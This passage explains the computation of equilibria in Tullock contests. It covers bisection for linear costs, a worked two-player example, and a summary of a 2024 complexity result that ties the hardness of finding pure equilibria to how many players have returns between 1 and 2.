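apart from a factor for the curvature of the costs. This looks like a logarithmic bound. But the restricted contest is close enough to the original only if x_min is proportional to ε, so the number of steps for the original contest grows like log(1/ε)/ε³.

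For linear costs, a computer can avoid following the players altogether. In equilibrium, a player with cost cᵢ who competes has a share of 1 − cᵢs, where s is the total effort, and a player for whom this would be negative stays out. The shares must add up to 1:

Σ max(0, 1 − cᵢs) = 1.

The left side falls as s rises, so bisection finds s in a logarithmic number of steps. With costs of 1 and 1/10, the equation is 2 − 1.1s = 1, and s is about 0.909. So the equilibrium is easy to compute even when best-response dynamics never reaches it.

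### Contests with increasing returns

In more general Tullock contests, a player's share is proportional to aᵢxᵢ^r, where aᵢ measures ability and r is the player's elasticity. A lottery contest has r = 1. When r is greater than 1, doubling effort more than doubles aᵢxᵢ^r, so a player may prefer staying out to competing with a small effort.

*The Complexity of Tullock Contests* (He, Yao and colleagues, 2024) shows that the difficulty of finding a pure equilibrium depends on how many players have an r above 1 and at most 2. If O(log n) players are in this range, an algorithm can decide whether a pure equilibrium exists and, if so, find an ε-equilibrium in time polynomial in n and log(1/ε). If more are allowed, deciding whether a pure equilibrium exists is NP-complete. No algorithm can then find an ε-equilibrium in time polynomial in n and log(1/ε) unless P = NP, but the paper gives one that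 takes time polynomial in n and 1/ε. Here ε is additive and the prize is 1.

The payoffs suggest why the boundary lies there. With linear costs, a player who competes and has a share of p at equilibrium spends rp(1 − p), which leaves a payoff of

p − rp(1 − p).

Staying out gives zero, so a player competes only if its share is at least 1 − 1/r. If r is above 2, the minimum share is more than half, and at most one such player can compete. If r is 1.5, the minimum is a third, and each of several such players may or may not compete. With m players in this range, there are 2ᵐ possible sets of competitors, which is polynomial in n if m is of order log n.

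Choosing competitors whose shares add up to exactly 1 resembles the knapsack problem, which also has no algorithm that runs in time polynomial in log(1/ε) unless P = NP.
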